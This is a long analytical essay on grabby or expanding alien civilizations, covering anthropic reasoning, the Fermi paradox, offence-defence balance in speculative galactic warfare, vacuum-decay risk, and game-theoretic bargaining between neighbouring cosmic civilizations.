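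The self-sampling assumption is that we should reason as if we were randomly selected from all observers of some kind. Olson explicitly uses it by assuming that we are typical among human-stage civilizations in unclaimed galaxies. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that Hanson and colleagues also use it, without saying so. The assumption favours theories on which the typical observer is like us, but it does not favour a theory for implying that there are more observers.

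Under the self-indication assumption, a theory that predicts twice as many observers in our position as another starts out twice as likely. This favours universes with many civilizations, and only the fact that nobody has taken our galaxy limits how many.

In the bubble model, let m be the expected number of expanding civilizations that would have reached us by now, so that the chance of finding our galaxy unclaimed is e⁻ᵐ. Suppose someone doesn't know the start rate and spreads their belief evenly over many powers of ten. Our unclaimed galaxy rules out values of m much above 1, but below that, a rate a million times lower fits just as well. Under the self-indication assumption, they also weight each value of m by the number of observers like us, which grows in proportion to m if a fixed share of civilizations expand. The probability density of m is then proportional to e⁻ᵐ. This gives a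 90% chance that m is between 0.1 and 10, which puts the start rate close to the highest that our unclaimed galaxy allows. On average, half of space is already claimed.

Giving more weight to universes with more observers like us can raise or lower the expected number of expanding civilizations, depending on what we are uncertain about. If we don't know how often intelligent life arises, it raises the number, because universes with more observers like us also have more expanding civilizations. If we don't know what share of civilizations expand, it lowers the number, because a universe with few expanders leaves more room for civilizations like ours. Hanson and colleagues note that this weighting favours large values of R, the ratio of non-expanding to expanding civilizations, in direct proportion to R.

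The best-known objection to the self-indication assumption is the "presumptuous philosopher", who becomes certain, without looking, that the universe is whichever size holds the most observers. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies similar reasoning to whether life can travel between stars on drifting rock. A universe where this happens might have a billion times more civilizations than one where it doesn't. By this reasoning, we probably live in such a universe, and many planets in our galaxy should have life. This result is better read as a warning about the method than as a discovery, because it draws a confident claim about biology from a philosophical rule.

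The third approach is to ask which policy would be best given that everyone who reasons as we do will adopt it too, rather than which universe we are probably in. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Finnveden with applying this to aliens in 2019, in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens when the universe is so large and old. For someone who cares about total value everywhere, a choice matters more in a universe with more decision-makers like them. So they act much as they would under the self-indication assumption, and plan mainly for universes in which civilizations are as common as they can be given that we see none.

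The two approaches can still give different answers. A comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* compares a theory in which Earth is certain to have life and all other planets are lifeless with one in which every planet has a 50% chance of life. The self-indication assumption favours the first theory two to one, because it counts only observers in exactly our situation. The decision-theoretic approach heavily favours the second, because minds that evolved elsewhere and reason as we do would make the same choice.

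### Does our early date show that others expand?

Even someone who accepts anthropic reasoning can reject the inference from human earliness. A future deadline can't have caused us to appear when we did, so Hanson and colleagues have to argue that it makes our date less surprising. Their argument has the same form as the Doomsday argument, which predicts that humanity will die out soon because otherwise we would be unusually early among all humans. Most people suspect that the Doomsday argument is flawed, and the same flaw could affect this inference.

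It is suspicious that the answer reverses when we change which observers we count. Among civilizations that appear in unclaimed galaxies, a deadline makes our date typical. But if civilizations fill the universe and last for billions of years, nearly all observers will live later, inside somebody's region. Among all observers, our date is then more unusual if others expand than if nobody does, which makes it evidence against expansion. Hanson and colleagues could answer that we already know we are outside any region, so we should compare ourselves only with others who are outside too. But we also know that the universe is 13.8 billion years old. Their argument works only if we set that knowledge aside, and it is hard to say why we should set aside one fact and not the other.

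The deadline also requires that some civilizations expand quickly, survive for billions of years, and stop new civilizations from appearing where they have settled. Because all three must be true, the theory may have a low starting probability, and fitting our date much better might not make up for that.

None of this substantially changes the region sizes that the model predicts if expanding civilizations exist. But it does mean that the date when humanity appeared is weak evidence that they exist.

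Whether any hard steps occurred is also open to question. In 2021, Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of the idea that some had, but Mills and co-authors published a reassessment of the model in 2025. Complex life may instead have evolved late because the planet had to change first. Large animals require a lot of oxygen, and Earth's air had little of it for most of its history. If complex life appeared soon after conditions allowed it, the long wait was a delay that involved no improbable accident. The hard-steps model can include delays, but each one shortens the time left for hard steps and lowers the estimate of n.

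A lower n would spread starts out more in time, so the regions would be fewer and larger, and our first meeting would probably come later. It would also make our early date less puzzling, but not fully explain it. If small stars are as good for life as large ones and planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, Hanson and colleagues put us in the earliest 1% whatever the number of hard steps. The main question is then whether planets of small stars are habitable, and astronomers have a better chance of settling that than the number of hard steps in Earth's past.

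### Expansion that is hard to see

The estimate of speed assumes that a settled region looks different from an empty one, but Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that it might not. Once a civilization has machines that can mine, build and repair in space without help, sending a 10-kilogram probe to a nearby star at 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which is trivial for such a civilization. Any civilization that wants to back up its knowledge or its living species would have reason to send some. But it would also have reason to keep the machines small, few and under tight control, because uncontrolled replication is dangerous and a backup doesn't require dismantling a galaxy.

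A civilization might also hide its expansion because visible engineering shows rivals where the resources are and could make the builder look like a threat. If the civilizations that spread furthest are those that can share space with others, they might be hard to see.

Ivliev concludes that an empty sky is weaker evidence than Hanson and colleagues assume. Hanson and colleagues partly agree. If regions look only slightly different from empty space, but we would still notice being inside one, their model can no longer be used to estimate expansion speed, but it can still be used to estimate the other two parameters. Astronomers could then look for faint circular borders in the sky.

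Regions could then be much smaller. Slow expansion would no longer conflict with what we see, and slow civilizations must start more often to claim the same share of space by the same date. In the toy case, cutting the expansion speed from 50% to 10% of the speed of light while keeping the halfway date fixed makes the regions 125 times smaller and 125 times more numerous. Our nearest neighbours would be about five times closer.

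Ivliev's paper is a conceptual argument about single galaxies, and it has a gap when applied to whole regions. A civilization that wants little more than backups would leave nearly all stars untouched, so it would not meaningfully compete for resources. One that wants as much energy as possible would have to collect it and eventually give off waste heat. Quiet expansion therefore seems most plausible as an early stage, or for civilizations with modest goals. Ivliev also does not claim that quiet probes are all around us. He argues that even quiet machines should have left something in the Solar System by now, and so favours the explanation that no old civilization capable of sending them ever arose near enough.

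### If nobody else is within reach

There may be no other civilizations to meet. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg's summary of a 2018 paper with Drexler and Ord, argues that there is a large probability of little or no alien life if we account for the full range of uncertainty about how often life, intelligence and technology arise. This holds even with the optimistic estimates in the existing literature. Sandberg objects that the usual case for aliens, which multiplies a huge number of planets by guesses at these rates, hides how little we know about them.

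Because the uncertainty about the origin of life covers many powers of ten, the expected number of civilizations can be high even if there is a good chance that we are alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that life starts easily, which would give a thousand civilizations in some volume, and a 50% chance that it is so hard that there would be practically none. The expected number is about 500, but there is still a 50% chance that the volume is empty. Finding no aliens then makes low numbers more likely.

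We would probably be alone if expanding civilizations started 2,000 times less often than Olson's typical rate. Two civilizations that start expanding today at half the speed of light can compete only if they are within about 16.7 billion light years of each other. At Olson's typical rate, about 20 would start within that distance of us every billion years. At a rate 2,000 times lower, there would be a 90% chance that none started there in ten billion years. A factor of 2,000 is small compared with our uncertainty about biology.

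The answer depends most on the anthropic assumptions. Suppose someone spreads their belief evenly over the twenty powers of ten below the highest rate that our surroundings allow. Without the self-indication assumption, we would be alone at about 17 of those 20 rates, a probability of more than 80%. With the assumption, and if a fixed share of civilizations expand, the probability that we are alone falls below one in a thousand. Telescopes are unlikely to settle the question soon, because we could not see fast neighbours. Discovering that life arose independently on another planet would help, because it would raise the lowest plausible rates.

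If we are alone, there would be at most one region, and its edge would be the farthest we could reach. In *Percolation of 'Civilisation' in a Homogeneous Isotropic Universe* (2023), Alinea and Jadrin simulated one civilization spreading through 5,000 randomly placed planets. Growth was slow at first, then fast, then slow again as free planets ran out. When they made dark energy expand space quickly enough, the civilization could never reach some of the planets. A real civilization travelling close to the speed of light could reach most of the 20 billion galaxies inside Ord's horizon.

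Even if our neighbourhood is empty now, life could still arise later in galaxies we left alone, because small stars will shine for trillions of years. If we settled those galaxies first, we would decide whether life could arise there. Conflict would also remain possible without aliens, because settlers too far apart to exchange messages could become strangers to each other. But all of them would descend from us, and their values would have developed from what we sent.

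## Whether attack or defence wins between neighbouring regions

A border between two regions lasts only if each civilization can keep the galaxies it reached first. The relative ease of attacking and defending, which military theorists call the offence-defence balance, varies with terrain and technology. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* gives the example of mountains, which favour the defender, and open ground, which favours the attacker. Defence dominance means that holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them.

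Suppose a galaxy is worth R to a would-be conqueror, the defender spends D on protecting it, and the attacker must spend k times as much as the defender to win. Conquest then pays only if

R > kD

If k is 1,000, a defender that spends slightly more than a thousandth of what a galaxy is worth on defending it is safe from anyone who wants the galaxy for its resources. Peace would then require no goodwill. Even a civilization that cared only about making paperclips would leave its neighbours alone, because attacking them would leave it with fewer paperclips.

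The most detailed case that k is large is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, a November 2025 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge, who is not a physicist and says so, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a Kardashev III civilization, one that uses the energy output of a whole galaxy. Both civilizations have every technology that known physics allows, so neither can travel faster than light. The short distance helps the attacker, since the galaxies on either side of most borders between regions would be farther apart.

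### Lasers

Each star in this scenario has a Dyson swarm, whose collectors can turn much of the star's light into a laser beam. Many stars firing at one spot could deliver about 10³⁵ watts, roughly 1% of the Milky Way's starlight. The target gets no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. Millidge calculates that it would vaporize Earth in ten microseconds, but the essay's own figures give

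t = 10³² J / 10³⁵ W = 10⁻³ s

which is a millisecond. This makes no difference to Earth.

A second error concerns how tightly an attacker can focus the beam. Light spreads out as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is

r = 1.22 λL / D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the aperture that sends the beam. For a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot with a radius of 300 kilometres, the aperture must be about 10¹¹ metres wide, or two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge mentions apertures of thousands of kilometres, which are far too small. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, catches this mistake but overcorrects. It puts the required width at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, enough to focus the beam on a spot less than 300 metres in radius.

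An aperture of 10¹¹ metres would fit inside the swarm around a single star, though the attacker would have to measure and correct the collectors' relative positions to within a fraction of a micrometre. A much smaller aperture would also work. An aperture of 1,000 kilometres spreads the beam over a circle 29 million kilometres in radius, so Earth receives only a twenty-millionth of the power. But a twenty-millionth of 10³⁵ watts would still destroy the planet in about six hours.

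The critique also objects that nobody could synchronize an array the size of a galaxy during a battle. This seems right but not very important, because beams from different stars only have to reach the same place at about the same time, not act as one beam, and the attacker can set the schedule beforehand.

The main difficulty is aiming. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the attacker must predict the target's movement over 5 million years. Stars move predictably, but an error of one millimetre per second in measuring a star's sideways speed would put the predicted position off by about the distance from Earth to the Sun. After long observation, an attacker might be able to aim accurately enough to hit a star and its swarm. Planets are harder to hit because they are smaller, unless the attacker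 uses a wide beam.

A target that steers is much harder still to hit. If a habitat changes its speed by one kilometre per second just after the light that shows its position has left, it could be anywhere within about 17 light years of its predicted position when the beam arrives. A beam of 10³⁵ watts spread over a circle of that radius delivers 1.3 watts per square metre, a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

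The attacker might also be able to sweep the beam across the entire galaxy, although Millidge dismisses this as taking far too much energy. Putting a billion joules on every square metre of the Milky Way's disc, enough to melt about ten centimetres of steel, takes 7 × 10⁵⁰ joules. At 10³⁵ watts this would take 220 million years, but an attacker using all the starlight in its galaxy could do it in a little over 2 million, which is not long for a war of this kind. So dispersal doesn't fully protect habitats with thin walls. However, Millidge's habitats carry enough hydrogen to run for billions of years, and that much fuel could also serve as very thick armour.

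### Projectiles

An attacker needs steerable weapons to hit moving targets. Millidge considers relativistic kill vehicles, objects fired at a large fraction of the speed of light. They carry no explosives, because at 90% of the speed of light each kilogram hits with the energy of 28 megatonnes of TNT. They can map the defender's galaxy as they approach, choose targets during the last tens of thousands of years of flight, and correct their course until they hit.

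Unlike a laser beam, a projectile travels behind the light that reveals it. If the defender first sees it at a distance d, the warning time is

t = (d/c) · (c/v − 1)

where v is the projectile's speed. At 90% of the speed of light, a defender that sees the launch from 2.5 million light years away has about 280,000 years to prepare. (Millidge gives 250,000, a slip that changes nothing.) The warning is much shorter if the defender misses the launch:

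| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Warning if seen at launch | Seen 100,000 light years away | Seen 1 light year away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of c | 28 megatonnes | 278,000 years | 11,000 years | 41 days |
| 99% of c | 131 megatonnes | 25,000 years | 1,000 years | 3.7 days |
| 99.9% of c | 459 megatonnes | 2,500 years | 100 years | 9 hours |

Attackers can gain surprise with fairly little extra energy by sending projectiles faster. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes three and a half times the energy and cuts the warning time by a factor of ten. Dust limits their speed, as it does for peaceful probes. A defender could scatter more dust along the likely approaches, which would damage the projectiles and make them glow.

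The defender only has to make a projectile miss, not stop it. Lasers can push the projectile sideways by burning material off one side, and can blind the sensors it would need to get back on course. The critique's example supports Millidge, although it is meant to show that deflection takes a lot of energy. In the example, a projectile of a million tonnes, travelling at 90% of the speed of light, is one light-hour from a target 100 kilometres across and will arrive in about 4,000 seconds. To make it miss, the defender must give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second, which takes about 10²⁰ joules according to the critique. Launching the projectile took 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, more than a million times as much.

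This estimate still slightly favours the defender, because it has 4,000 seconds to act only if it was already tracking the projectile. If it first sees the projectile at a distance of one light-hour, the light takes an hour to arrive, leaving less than 400 seconds to act, so the push has to be more than ten times as strong. Early detection therefore matters a great deal. According to both Millidge and the critique, defenders are likely to spread sensors throughout their galaxy. Millidge would also place sensors far outside it.

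The million-to-one ratio is also not k, the ratio for the whole war. An attacker could send trillions of projectiles along with decoys, and each projectile could break into many small ones that swerve at random. The defender also spends resources on sensors, missed shots and lasers that stand idle between attacks. Millidge expects the defender to keep the advantage despite all this, which seems plausible because the attacker has to accelerate every decoy too. But nobody has done the calculations for a large attack, which matter more than any of the errors above.

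### Invasion fleets

Projectiles and lasers can only destroy, so an attacker that wants to gain anything has to brake and land. The fuel for braking can far outweigh the payload, as it does in Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe, so an invasion takes far more resources than a bombardment. An invasion is also easy to see, because a rocket brakes by firing its exhaust toward its destination. Millidge expects a large fleet's braking burn to last thousands of years and to be visible to the defenders throughout. A magnetic sail saves fuel by braking against thin gas, but it also glows.

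The fleet would then face a civilization with all its industry nearby, while its own reinforcements were millions of years away. Millidge therefore puts invasion at the end of the war. The attacker would first map its target for millions of years, then launch projectiles early enough to arrive with the first laser beams. It would aim mainly at sensors and defensive lasers. It would not see the results until 5 million years after firing the lasers, so it would have to keep firing without them until then. If the defences eventually weakened, the attacker would send small self-replicating probes to settle among the wreckage, build their own lasers and fight from inside, where information is hundreds or thousands of years old instead of millions.

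Such a probe would be the attacker's best chance. If it multiplied as fast as the machines in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury project, the defender would have to find it within a few decades of its landing. A civilization that watches every part of its galaxy should find this easy, but a million years of bombardment could make it hard.

### What safety costs

The defence works only if a civilization accepts the inconvenience of not relying on swarms around stars, since an attacker knows where the stars will be. In Millidge's scenario, it extracts the hydrogen from its stars and shares it among billions of habitats, which burn it in fusion reactors and change their orbits at random every few thousand years. Millidge writes that attacking such a civilization would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The civilization must be able to do without anything that has to stay in one place, such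 as machinery that draws power from the black hole at the galaxy's centre. It also keeps spare industry cold and dark on obscure orbits, and enough weapons to strike back.

Steering uses fuel, and scattered fusion reactors are probably less efficient than collectors around a star. Scattering also slows any mind spread across several habitats. Light crosses a computer 1,000 kilometres wide in about three milliseconds, but takes a year to travel between habitats one light year apart, about ten billion times as long. The largest and fastest minds therefore have to be compact, which makes them good targets. The civilization can't wait for a threat before scattering, because laser beams arrive without warning. But each habitat could still hold a very large mind, so scattering mainly rules out the very largest ones.

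These losses belong in D along with the lasers and sensors. If the most valuable things a civilization can build only work when they stay still, D could be a large share of R, and the defender would be safe but have much less left for other uses. Millidge thinks a prepared civilization would have to divert only a small fraction of its resources. This is a guess, and the actual fraction depends on what the civilization wants to do with its galaxy.

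The balance between attack and defence is also debated for satellites around Earth. Inkstick argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting it towards defence, because destroying a few of them no longer achieves much. Others argue that space favours the attacker, since it offers nowhere to hide and no high ground to fortify. Both views concern machines that are minutes away from their enemies, so they are weak evidence about conflict on the scale of galaxies.

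The critique makes two further objections about how well a scattered civilization could hide. Millidge suggests sheltering valuable equipment behind a black hole, and the critique replies that the hole's gravity focuses light there. This is true except in a small zone close to the hole, so the shelter is nearly useless, but the defence does not depend on it. The critique also points out that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. That would help a homing projectile but not a laser, which can only be aimed at where the heat was 5 million years ago.

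The critique still reaches Millidge's conclusion that defence probably wins. Correcting the physics generally makes attacking harder, because a tight beam and a sharp image of the target both require a much larger array.

### Unequal, young and close rivals

Millidge's result assumes equal sides. That doesn't quite make it circular, as the critique claims, because equal sides could have turned out to favour the attacker. But real neighbours may be very unequal. In Olson's example, two civilizations expand at 90% of the speed of light, and the earlier one ends up with about 25 times the volume of the later one. Much of that advantage would be hard to use in a war, because mass from deep inside a region takes a very long time to reach the border, and beams from there rely on even older information. Near the border, both sides have about the same number of galaxies.

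Wiblin presented Millidge's argument in a 2026 episode for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. One commenter asked whether a civilization with a billion-year lead could overwhelm its neighbour with numbers. If technology eventually reaches a limit, as Millidge assumes, the older civilization would have more galaxies but no better weapons. If technology keeps improving, Millidge's argument hardly applies to a conflict with an older rival.

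Young civilizations are in more danger. Millidge thinks a civilization still building its first swarms could lose them all in a surprise attack, and when two regions first touch, the galaxies on both sides of the border are newly settled. The information delay protects them to some extent. If an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees a half-built galaxy, its attack will arrive at least 5 million years after the light it saw left that galaxy. By then the settlers will have long since finished building and dispersed, if they are as quick as Olson expects.

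Wiblin emphasizes that humanity is much more exposed than any of these. Everyone lives on one planet with a predictable orbit, and a Kardashev III civilization could build telescopes to see its forests from another galaxy. Wiblin thinks Earth's survival is good evidence that no hostile civilization of this kind is nearby, and considers an attack in the next thousand years very unlikely. By then we could have backups on random orbits around the Sun. Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if Earth had been destroyed. But an attacker in Andromeda sees Earth as it was long before cities existed. It could have a reason to fire now only if it attacked every planet with life, and it has already had hundreds of millions of years to do that.

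Defence is weakest between rivals in the same galaxy. *Colder War*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes four conditions that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War: attackers could hit everywhere at once, each hit was devastating, nobody could block it, and nobody could see it coming in time to respond. Lasers meet all four conditions against fixed targets at any distance, and at short distances they also threaten moving targets. If two factions are 10,000 light years apart, the attacker's information about the target is 20,000 years old when the beam arrives. A habitat dodging at one kilometre per second can't get far in that time, so a beam of 10³⁵ watts could cover every place it might be and still be about 60 times as bright as sunlight at Earth. Millidge thinks defence keeps a small advantage even within a galaxy.

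Two expanding civilizations would face each other in this way only in the rare galaxies that they reach at nearly the same time. Millidge expects short wars there, followed by a clean division. But a civilization could also split, and Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* suggests that the fight within it may be bigger than the clashes where civilizations meet. Hanson writes that a government that wants to control competition and changing values at home has reason to stop its people from founding colonies it can't supervise. One group that slips away can undo the ban. This struggle would take place among neighbours, where attack is most effective.

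### Attackers who don't want the galaxy

The condition R > kD assumes that the attacker wants resources. An attacker that hates its neighbour, or strongly wants to stop what the neighbour does, may attack even if it uses more resources than it gains. If both sides have dispersed, such an attacker could keep up a bombardment more or less forever with what Millidge considers a small but noticeable part of its energy. The defender would survive, but could never safely gather its industry in one place again. Wiblin notes that other civilizations would see such a war and might intervene, and that an attacker with a specific demand could probably get what it wants with fewer resources by negotiating.

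Somebody might also release machines that only destroy, such as self-replicating probes that attack every sign of technology. Hanson argued in 2015, in a post now collected in *Our Future*, that this situation would be unstable. Sometimes a group of destroyers would try to grow rapidly in a volume it seemed to control, and once one group succeeded, the others would have little chance of stopping it. If he is right, the galaxy would end up with an expanding civilization run by former destroyers instead of staying empty, which is reassuring only to someone who prefers that outcome.

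Some commenters on Wiblin's episode doubted that we can say anything useful about weapons so far in the future. One compared such predictions to the early belief that aircraft would be stable "boats in the sky", when real aircraft turned out to need constant piloting. Others suggested cloaked projectiles, or probes that carry one end of a wormhole and bring an army through it on arrival. A wormhole would remove the attacker's supply problem, but it would also let the defender move forces instantly. Millidge accepts that we can't predict the outcome if such things are possible. A less exotic attack would be a message that takes over any machine that reads it. It would travel at the speed of light and take almost no resources to send. Both Millidge and Hanson expect advanced civilizations to be largely immune to such messages, Millidge because cryptography currently favours the defender.

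### Arming the border

Preparing for war could be ruinous even if no war starts. Hanson's *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022) begins from the same fact as Millidge, that long-range beams are useless against targets that move unpredictably, so whoever has more military resources near a place will usually win there. If the parts of a civilization trust each other no more than they trust strangers, the border between two civilizations is like any internal border, and every part arms itself equally against all its neighbours. But if the parts cooperate better with each other than with strangers, they will expect more trouble at the border and want to send resources there.

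Suppose one civilization taxes its interior more effectively and moves the proceeds faster. It eventually has far more forces on its side of the border, and the neighbour might surrender or flee without a fight. The winner could then keep advancing. Hanson suggests that a pace of about 2% of the speed of light might be enough to take the neighbour's entire territory in the roughly hundred billion years before cosmic expansion separates the galaxy clusters. A young civilization would have to decide how much to fear this long before it knew anything about its neighbours. It might therefore spend most of its resources on forces that turned out to be useless because the other side had done the same. Hanson lists what has to be true for this to happen:

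- civilizations care about the very distant future
- they can move military resources quickly and cheaply, but can't easily turn them back to civilian use
- defence has little advantage over attack
- governments are strong enough to tax the interior and arm the border
- governments are too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering when it is outmatched.

The expansion of space makes the speed less alarming because it limits how far the front can advance. In a war that starts a billion years from now, a front moving at 2% of the speed of light can cover at most about 300 million light years of comoving distance. If the border is roughly flat, the attacker would take more than four fifths of a region with a radius of 200 million light years, the smallest size that Hanson and colleagues' estimates imply. It would take about 6% of a region with a radius of a billion light years.

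Taking all of the larger region would require an advance at about 13% of the speed of light, and moving heavy equipment that fast takes a lot of energy. At 2% of the speed of light, a kilogram has kinetic energy equal to about 3% of the energy released by fusing a kilogram of hydrogen. At 13%, its kinetic energy exceeds the full fusion energy, even before counting the energy needed to brake. Settlers avoid this problem by sending a tiny seed that grows on arrival, but Hanson sees no similar way to move an army, unless the receiving end can recover the energy used to launch it.

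If Millidge is right about defence, the third condition on Hanson's list fails, and a civilization could protect itself with local forces instead of taking resources from its interior. Hanson and Millidge therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Hanson describes what happens if defence has only a small advantage, and Millidge gives reasons to expect a large one. But young civilizations have to choose their policy before they can be sure how large the advantage is, so some of the waste could happen even in a universe where attacking is never worthwhile.

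Where three regions meet, two civilizations can join forces against the third, even if all three are equally strong. As the two advance, they partly surround the third, which makes the next advance easier. Hanson expects this danger to push civilizations to look alike, so that others will choose them as allies.

### Destroying space itself

An advantage in defence offers no protection against an act that destroys everything without capturing anything. The clearest example is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If a lower state exists, a sufficiently extreme event might tip a small patch of space into it. The patch would then grow at almost the speed of light, changing the laws of physics inside it and destroying everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming or deflect it, and spreading out within a galaxy wouldn't help.

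Jordan Stone, who writes about the long-term risks of settling space, argues that expansion makes such a disaster more likely because it multiplies the number of independent groups that could cause one. If there are N such groups, and each has a chance p of triggering vacuum decay in any given century, the probability that nobody has done so after t centuries is roughly

e^(−Npt)

If each of 100 billion settled star systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting a galaxy-wide disaster that nobody can defend against, the total risk is about 10% per century, and the galaxy has an even chance of lasting 700 years. Ord has made the similar point that such a galaxy would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of this kind of risk every century. Settling more places protects a civilization from local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but it raises the risk from disasters that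 nobody can defend against.

Stone also applies this argument to other speculative dangers, including forms of matter that convert whatever they touch and ideas harmful enough to topple a civilization. Stone's estimate of the probability that at least one such danger is real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies from day to day, between 20% and 70%.

One reply is that p may be zero. Cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years at energies far beyond those of any particle accelerator without triggering vacuum decay. This makes an accident in an ordinary experiment unlikely, though an advanced civilization could create conditions that never occur in nature. We also can't infer much safety from the lack of vacuum decay near us so far, since no one would be around to observe it. If triggering decay requires the energy output of a whole galaxy, then each galaxy has at most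 a few groups that could do it, instead of billions.

Another reply is that vacuum decay gives nobody any resources, so a civilization that wants to use its galaxy has good reason to avoid it. It could still happen through accidents, attackers who want destruction for its own sake, or threats made in bargaining that go wrong. A civilization that uses up its resources quickly would also lose little if the universe ended soon afterwards. With enough independent groups, even rare motives are likely to turn up somewhere.

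The best reply, which Stone takes seriously, is that the groups may not be independent. If the same AI runs every star system, or if advanced minds all come to agree that nobody should take this risk, then there is in effect one decision rather than 100 billion, and the chance of disaster is close to either zero or one. A founding civilization has some control over this, because it chooses what it sends out. Stone also considers limiting how much any group may own, with an enforcer to keep the peace, and building monitoring into every settlement. But an enforcer strong enough to police a galaxy could become corrupt or cause the disaster itself, and the monitoring would have to work in all of the settlements forever.

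None of these measures would bind a neighbour that arose independently. Stone concludes that if aliens exist, caution becomes less useful and the pressure to expand grows, because a civilization that stays small cannot influence what the others do. That argument works only if a larger civilization could influence its neighbours, which strong defences would make difficult.

Cosmic expansion will eventually bring what Ord calls the era of isolation, when each group of galaxies will be safe from disasters that start in the others. A growing patch of decayed vacuum can't spread faster than light, so one that started today beyond our event horizon would never reach us. Until that era begins, a civilization is exposed to disasters started by any other civilization whose light can still reach it.

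## Bargaining and merger between regions

Strong defences would let two neighbouring civilizations ignore each other, but both could often do better by making a deal. How much better depends on what they want and on whether they can rely on promises that must hold for billions of years.

"Merging" can mean any of three arrangements between neighbouring civilizations. In the loosest, they keep the border and trade across it. In the second, they jointly run some galaxies near the border under rules both accept, while each keeps the rest of its region. In a full merger, both hand everything over to one successor agent, which then pursues a compromise between their goals.

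Sandberg, in *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, expects civilizations to trade information or services rather than raw materials, because shipping materials that far would use up their value. The most valuable service may be for a civilization to use its own galaxies in a way its neighbour likes. The two sides would then need to exchange only the agreement and some evidence that each is keeping it.

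### What a deal has to beat

In bargaining theory, neither side will accept a deal that gives it less than its disagreement point, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. For neighbours with strong defences, this is roughly what each can achieve with its own region. If attack is feasible, it is what each could expect from a war.

Many deals usually pass this test, so the theory needs a way to choose among them. Suppose the two sides would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, and u₁ and u₂ with one. The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the deal that maximizes

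(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Nash derived his bargaining solution from four conditions. No other deal may be better for both sides, sides in identical positions must get the same, and removing options that nobody chose must not change the result. The result also can't depend on the units in which each side measures its own satisfaction. This last condition is useful when aliens bargain, because they have no common scale for comparing how much each of them wants something.

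A side that would do well without a deal can hold out for more, so the strong get better terms than the weak. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* accepts this as unavoidable, although it conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness. A latecomer confined to a small region would have little to bargain with, however admirable its goals.

Efficient deals, meaning those that nobody can improve for one side without hurting the other, also have a simple mathematical form. Assume that both sides maximize expected utility, so each scores every possible outcome and picks the plan with the highest average score, weighted by probability. The two sides can always toss a coin between two deals, which gives each of them the average of the two. The set of achievable pairs (u₁, u₂) therefore has no dents in its outer edge, and a straight line can touch it at any point on that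 edge without cutting through it. Every efficient deal then maximizes

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

for some pair of weights. The economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem in 1955. If a group also maximizes expected utility, and it never goes against a preference that all its members share, then its goal must be a weighted sum of theirs. This is why most proposals for merging two agents involve adding up their goals.

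### Sharing the same galaxies

Suppose two civilizations hold 100 galaxies each. A galaxy is worth 1 to a civilization that has it entirely to itself, and nothing if the neighbour does. Without a deal, each gets 100. Now suppose there is a hybrid use that gives both sides 80% of what they could get from a galaxy of their own. If they apply it to all 200 galaxies, each gets

200 × 0.8 = 160

Each gains as much as if it had acquired another 60 galaxies. Conquering the neighbour at no cost would have gained it 100.

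If the hybrid is worth h per galaxy to each side, each gets 200h from the deal, compared with 100 from splitting the galaxies. Both sides gain if h is greater than 0.5 and lose if it is less.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether the future will go well, calls two goals "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. A hybrid is much harder to find when goals are specific and have no upper limit, because each side wants all matter in its own ideal arrangement. Steel used for paperclips can't also be used for staples, so a hybrid would give each side about half of what it wants at best (h ≈ 0.5). Similar goals aren't necessarily easier to combine. Two groups that worship different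 gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

Civilizations can also gain without a hybrid if they value different things. Forethought suggests that some groups might want rocky planets, beautiful places, or resources close to home, while others don't care about these. Some may also be in more of a hurry, or more willing to take risks. The easiest partners are those whose goals take few resources to satisfy. If one group wanted a pleasant, recognizably human society and the other wanted as much total wellbeing as possible, the first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

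Buhler's *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues that whether civilizations cooperate or fight when they meet depends heavily on their values, and that almost nobody studies what those values might be. One discouraging clue is that systems whose goals have no upper limit, which are the worst candidates for hybrids, also have the strongest reason to expand and so may be common at borders.

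Two civilizations could run the hybrid without merging, each on its own side of the border. But this gives both of them a reason to cheat:

| | Neighbour runs the hybrid | Neighbour uses its galaxies only for itself |
|---|---|---|
| **We run the hybrid** | 160 for us, 160 for them | 80 for us, 180 for them |
| **We use our galaxies only for ourselves** | 180 for us, 80 for them | 100 for us, 100 for them |

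Each side gets 20 more by cheating, whatever its neighbour does, but if both cheat they are back at 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

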